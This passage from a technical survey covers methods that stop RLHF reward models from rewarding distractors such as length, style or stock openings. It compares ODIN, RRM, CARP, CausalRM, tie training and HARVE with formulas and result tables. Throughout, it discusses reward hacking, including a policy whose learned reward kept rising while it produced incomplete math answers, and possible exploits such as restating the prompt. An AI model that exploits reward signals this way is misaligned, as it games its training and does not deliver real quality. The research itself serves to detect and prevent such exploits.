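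$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(r_q + r_\ell) + \lambda\big(|\rho(r_q,\text{length})| - \rho(r_\ell,\text{length})\big),$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual preference loss and $\rho$ is a correlation. The sum of the two scores has to explain the labels, while the penalty moves everything that varies with length into $r_\ell$. The policy then trains on $r_q$ alone.

The designer has to identify length as a distractor in advance, and the method also removes the effect of length where length matters to quality. If true quality has a correlation of $c$ with length, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with true quality. This limit is 0.95 for $c=0.3$, a small loss, but falls to 0.80 for $c=0.6$.

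### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Another approach changes the training comparisons so that the distractor no longer predicts the winner. The simplest version discards data until long and short answers win equally often. When *A Long Way to Go* did this, held-out accuracy fell on all three datasets, to 52.6% on WebGPT. Held-out accuracy was again a poor guide to the policy. On Stack it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons.

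On RLCD, the correlation between score and length was still 0.62 after balancing. The paper suggests that training is dominated by a minority of easy comparisons where length gives the right answer. Balancing is also limited in theory. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that it removes the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, but not the leakage through correlation with causal features.

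Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, keep all the data and add to it. For each prompt with a better and a worse answer, their method works as follows:

1. Take the answer pairs from two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives four off-topic answers.
2. Compare each of the prompt's own two answers with each of the four, and label the prompt's own answer as the winner. This gives eight comparisons.
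3. Compare the four off-topic answers with one another, and label all six comparisons as ties.

In the eight new decisive comparisons, half of the winners and half of the losers are better answers, and the rest are worse ones. Any feature that does not depend on the prompt is therefore equally common on both sides on average. If winners were originally longer by $\mu$ tokens, the average difference over all 15 comparisons is only $\mu/15$. The same cancellation applies to bold type, emojis or a stock opening phrase, so nobody has to specify which feature to cancel.

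Many of these comparisons are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these increased the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

A model can fit this data and still reward length, although Liu and colleagues argue that a model fitted to it can't depend on features unrelated to the prompt. Suppose a model gives 10 points for being on topic and, for on-topic answers only, one more point per hundred words. On-topic answers then beat off-topic ones, off-topic answers tie, and the longer of two on-topic answers wins. This model fits every added label, and it fits the original labels as well as length does. Whether training avoids this solution has to be tested.

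The results suggest that it mostly does. The next table compares policies trained by direct preference optimisation on labels from each reward model. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to a set of prompts, and the adjusted rate corrects for the judge's bias towards longer responses. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Reward model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
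|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's benefit therefore persists after policy training, mostly in the form of much shorter answers with about the same raw win rate. The ties added almost nothing. Choosing the best of 64 answers put more pressure on the reward models, and in that setting RRM also raised the raw win rate, from 57.6% to 63.0%.

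The labels are wrong when the off-topic answer is better. For example, if a prompt asks for something dangerous, a polite refusal written for another prompt may be the best answer, but the method marks it as worse than a reply that complies.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues try to strengthen the causal feature instead of weakening the distractors. Their method, published in April 2026 and named CARP, assumes that a good answer contains enough information to work out what the prompt was, and that padding and flattery do not help with this. It has three stages:

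1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different sources. The four share the content that the prompt called for but differ in style.
2. Convert each answer into a sparse list of features from a language model, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the prompt's hidden state from them. Since style varies among answers to the same prompt, it does not help the prediction.
3. Define an answer's error $s$ as the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden state, and train the reward model $r$ with the loss

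$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big),$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ sets the strength.

If the loss reaches its minimum, the learned reward equals the reward from ordinary training minus $k\,s$. Suppose ordinary training would score the winner 1.0 above the loser. CARP widens that gap to 1.6 if the winner's $ks$ is 0.6 lower than the loser's, and narrows it to 0.4 if its $ks$ is 0.6 higher.

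With the published settings, the extra term may instead act mostly as a filter on the second pass through the data, dropping comparisons whose winner strays from the prompt. For the larger model, $k$ is 64,000, so an error gap of 0.0001 shifts the value inside $\sigma$ by 6.4. If the winner has the higher error and the reward model scores both answers equally, a comparison with that gap has about a three-hundredth of its usual influence on training. The extra term is switched off during the first pass.

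The decoder detects padding. Its error was lower on the preferred answer than on a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at separating preferred from rejected answers, so its error reflects style rather than quality. In the double-rewrite test, the CARP reward model scored the shorter version higher 48.0% of the time, which is close to chance. It scored the on-topic answer higher than the one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases.

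The gains beyond benchmarks are small. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the answers became 3% shorter. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy on the model, so they did not test whether a policy would exploit it by restating the prompt in every answer, which would make the prompt easy for the decoder to recover.

CARP needs no list of distractors, but it assumes that style is unrelated to the prompt, which is false when someone asks for a long or cheerful reply. Refusals are a known problem because they contain little of what a harmful prompt asked for. Lu and colleagues switch the term off when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold, which affects about 7% of the training data. Accuracy on safety comparisons still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model, and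 from 83.2% to 79.1% with a 2-billion-parameter model. A false answer can also get a low error if it is fluent and relevant.

### Splitting the hidden state

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from January 2026, divides the model's internal summary of the prompt and answer into two parts. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into 128 numbers $z^c$, which are supposed to hold the causal features, and 512 numbers $z^{nc}$ for everything else. The reward depends only on $z^c$. The method, called CausalRM, minimises

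$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}^{nc} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}} .$$

- $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, computed from $z^c$.
- The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry.
- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together, so that the encoder does not simply discard information.
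- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second scorer that tries to predict the winner from $z^{nc}$. The scorer learns to reduce this loss while the encoder learns to increase it, which drives information about the labels out of $z^{nc}$.

Nobody has to specify the distractors, but the loss also has no independent information about which features are causal. If labellers favour long answers, length helps to predict the labels. The adversarial term then pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term pushes it into $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. Only the limit on information in $z^c$ counteracts this.

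CausalRM nonetheless did well in a test with a planted distractor. The experimenters put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in the training data, then before 30% of both in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. Removing the adversarial term lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, so the term helps, though the reason isn't clear from the loss itself. The paper calls this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase is a stock opening that expresses no agreement with the user's beliefs.

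The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where the true reward is known because a program can check the final answer. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the share of problems that a policy solved after reinforcement learning with that reward model. The "new problems" come from datasets that the reward models were not trained on. The information-bottleneck model limits the information in a single hidden summary without splitting it. The goal-conditioned model learns its summary by contrasting good and bad answers.

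| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Problems solved, familiar datasets | Problems solved, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Information bottleneck | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Goal-conditioned | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The bottleneck model was less than two points behind the ordinary one in held-out accuracy, but the policy trained on it became far worse than the starting policy. The trained policy often produced incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format, while the learned reward kept rising. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%, with the rest tied.

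CausalRM's scores on correct solutions also barely changed with length, which is desirable for mathematics. The paper includes no tests on prompts where length or tone should affect the score, so the harm from suppressing a relevant feature is unknown.

### Learning from ties

If the designer can name the distractor, ties offer a more targeted correction. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in the distractor. Moya and colleagues proposed adding such pairs to the training data in May 2026, with either answer labelled as the winner at random. If the model scores the two answers $m$ apart, the average loss on a tie is

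$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. It is 0.69 there and 2.02 at $m=4$.

In the earlier example of the formula for a distractor's weight, the causal feature had a weight of 0.40 and the distractor 0.20. Tied pairs do not differ in the causal feature, and their differences in the distractor average zero, so they increase only $\Sigma_{zz}$, the term for squared differences in the distractor. Adding as many ties as there are comparisons, with equally large differences in the distractor, raises $\Sigma_{zz}$ from 1 to 2. The causal feature's weight then rises to 0.46 and the distractor's falls to 0.09. With nine times as many ties, the weights are 0.49 and 0.02. Unlike an ordinary weight penalty, ties shrink only the distractor's weight, and the causal feature's weight grows to account for what the distractor had wrongly explained.

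Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues therefore added a step to select useful ties. They trained a model on the ordinary comparisons, used it to score a pool of candidate ties, kept those with the largest score gap between the two answers, and retrained from the beginning. They tested this with direct preference optimisation on a language model with 1 billion parameters.

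In one task, the model recommends hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine the true reward, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, agree with it in 85% of the training data. In the other task, the safe answer to a risky request always wins and usually contains more of a certain emoji. The table shows accuracy when the distractor no longer predicts the winner.

| Task | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
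|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

When the hotel details favoured the wrong answer, accuracy was 30.5% without ties and 95.3% with all of them. But on emoji comparisons like the original training data, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, as one would expect after removing a cue that did predict those labels.

When the researchers continued training the existing model with all the emoji ties instead of retraining from the beginning, accuracy rose to 81.7%, but the average squared score gap between tied answers grew from 20.7 to 24.7. With retraining from the beginning, the gap was 0.7. The accuracy gain therefore did not show that the model had stopped using the emojis.

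All these figures measure how the trained language model ranks answers it is given. The experiments did not examine the answers the model writes, so they do not show whether ties prevent exploitation.

Unlike a general penalty, ties can be limited to certain kinds of prompt. A designer who wants a model to ignore padding can add ties for factual questions and leave out prompts that ask for an essay. But someone has to judge that the two answers are equally good. The discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, raises the case in which the answers only look equal to a careful judge. These ties can still teach the model to ignore features that mislead a hasty judge, but not features that also mislead the careful judge.

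### Changing a reward model after its training

*HARVE* corrects a trained reward model without retraining it. A typical language reward model computes its score as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The method compares good answers with exploitative ones to find the directions in which $h$ moves when an answer uses a known exploit. It then subtracts from $w$ its component along those directions, so that moving $h$ along them no longer changes the score. Across eight reward models, this resisted the exploits better than fine-tuning did and preserved general accuracy. The method requires examples of each exploit, and it removes the direction for every prompt, including prompts where the exploited feature is relevant.

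*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the reward model throughout policy training, using the policy's hidden states as an extra input. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate by 2.9% to 6.1%. The new training pairs consist of the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest, so they contain no evidence against a distractor it already rewards.

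### Comparisons between the methods

Most comparisons between methods come from papers that propose a competing method. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains on answers designed to fool the reward model, reports that RRM's added comparisons are effective. Lu and colleagues reran RRM on a tenth of its original data, with a model that scores each answer separately instead of reading both at once. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. All the models have 9 billion parameters.

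| Category | RRM, original study | RRM, rerun | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.3 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Difficult chat | +14.0 | +4.6 | +5.5 |
| Safety | +5.4 | −8.8 | −1.5 |
| Reasoning | −4.0 | +8.5 | +7.0 |

Only the gain on difficult chat appears in both studies of RRM. The effects on safety and reasoning went in opposite directions in the two studies, so they probably depend more on the data and the type of model than on the idea behind RRM. The fall in safety would fit the problem with borrowed refusals, but the original study's gain does not. With 2-billion-parameter models, RRM scored 75.5% overall, CARP 74.5% and the ordinary model 72.5%.

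The CausalRM paper compared its method with ODIN and with a penalty that makes the distribution of scores similar across groups of answers, such as short and long ones. For both alternatives, the distractor was specified in advance. In the test with the planted phrase, accuracy was 66.7% for ODIN, 67.1% for the group penalty and 70.6% for CausalRM. On mathematics, CausalRM's average score also varied least with length. These comparisons measured only the reward models' accuracy and sensitivity to distractors.
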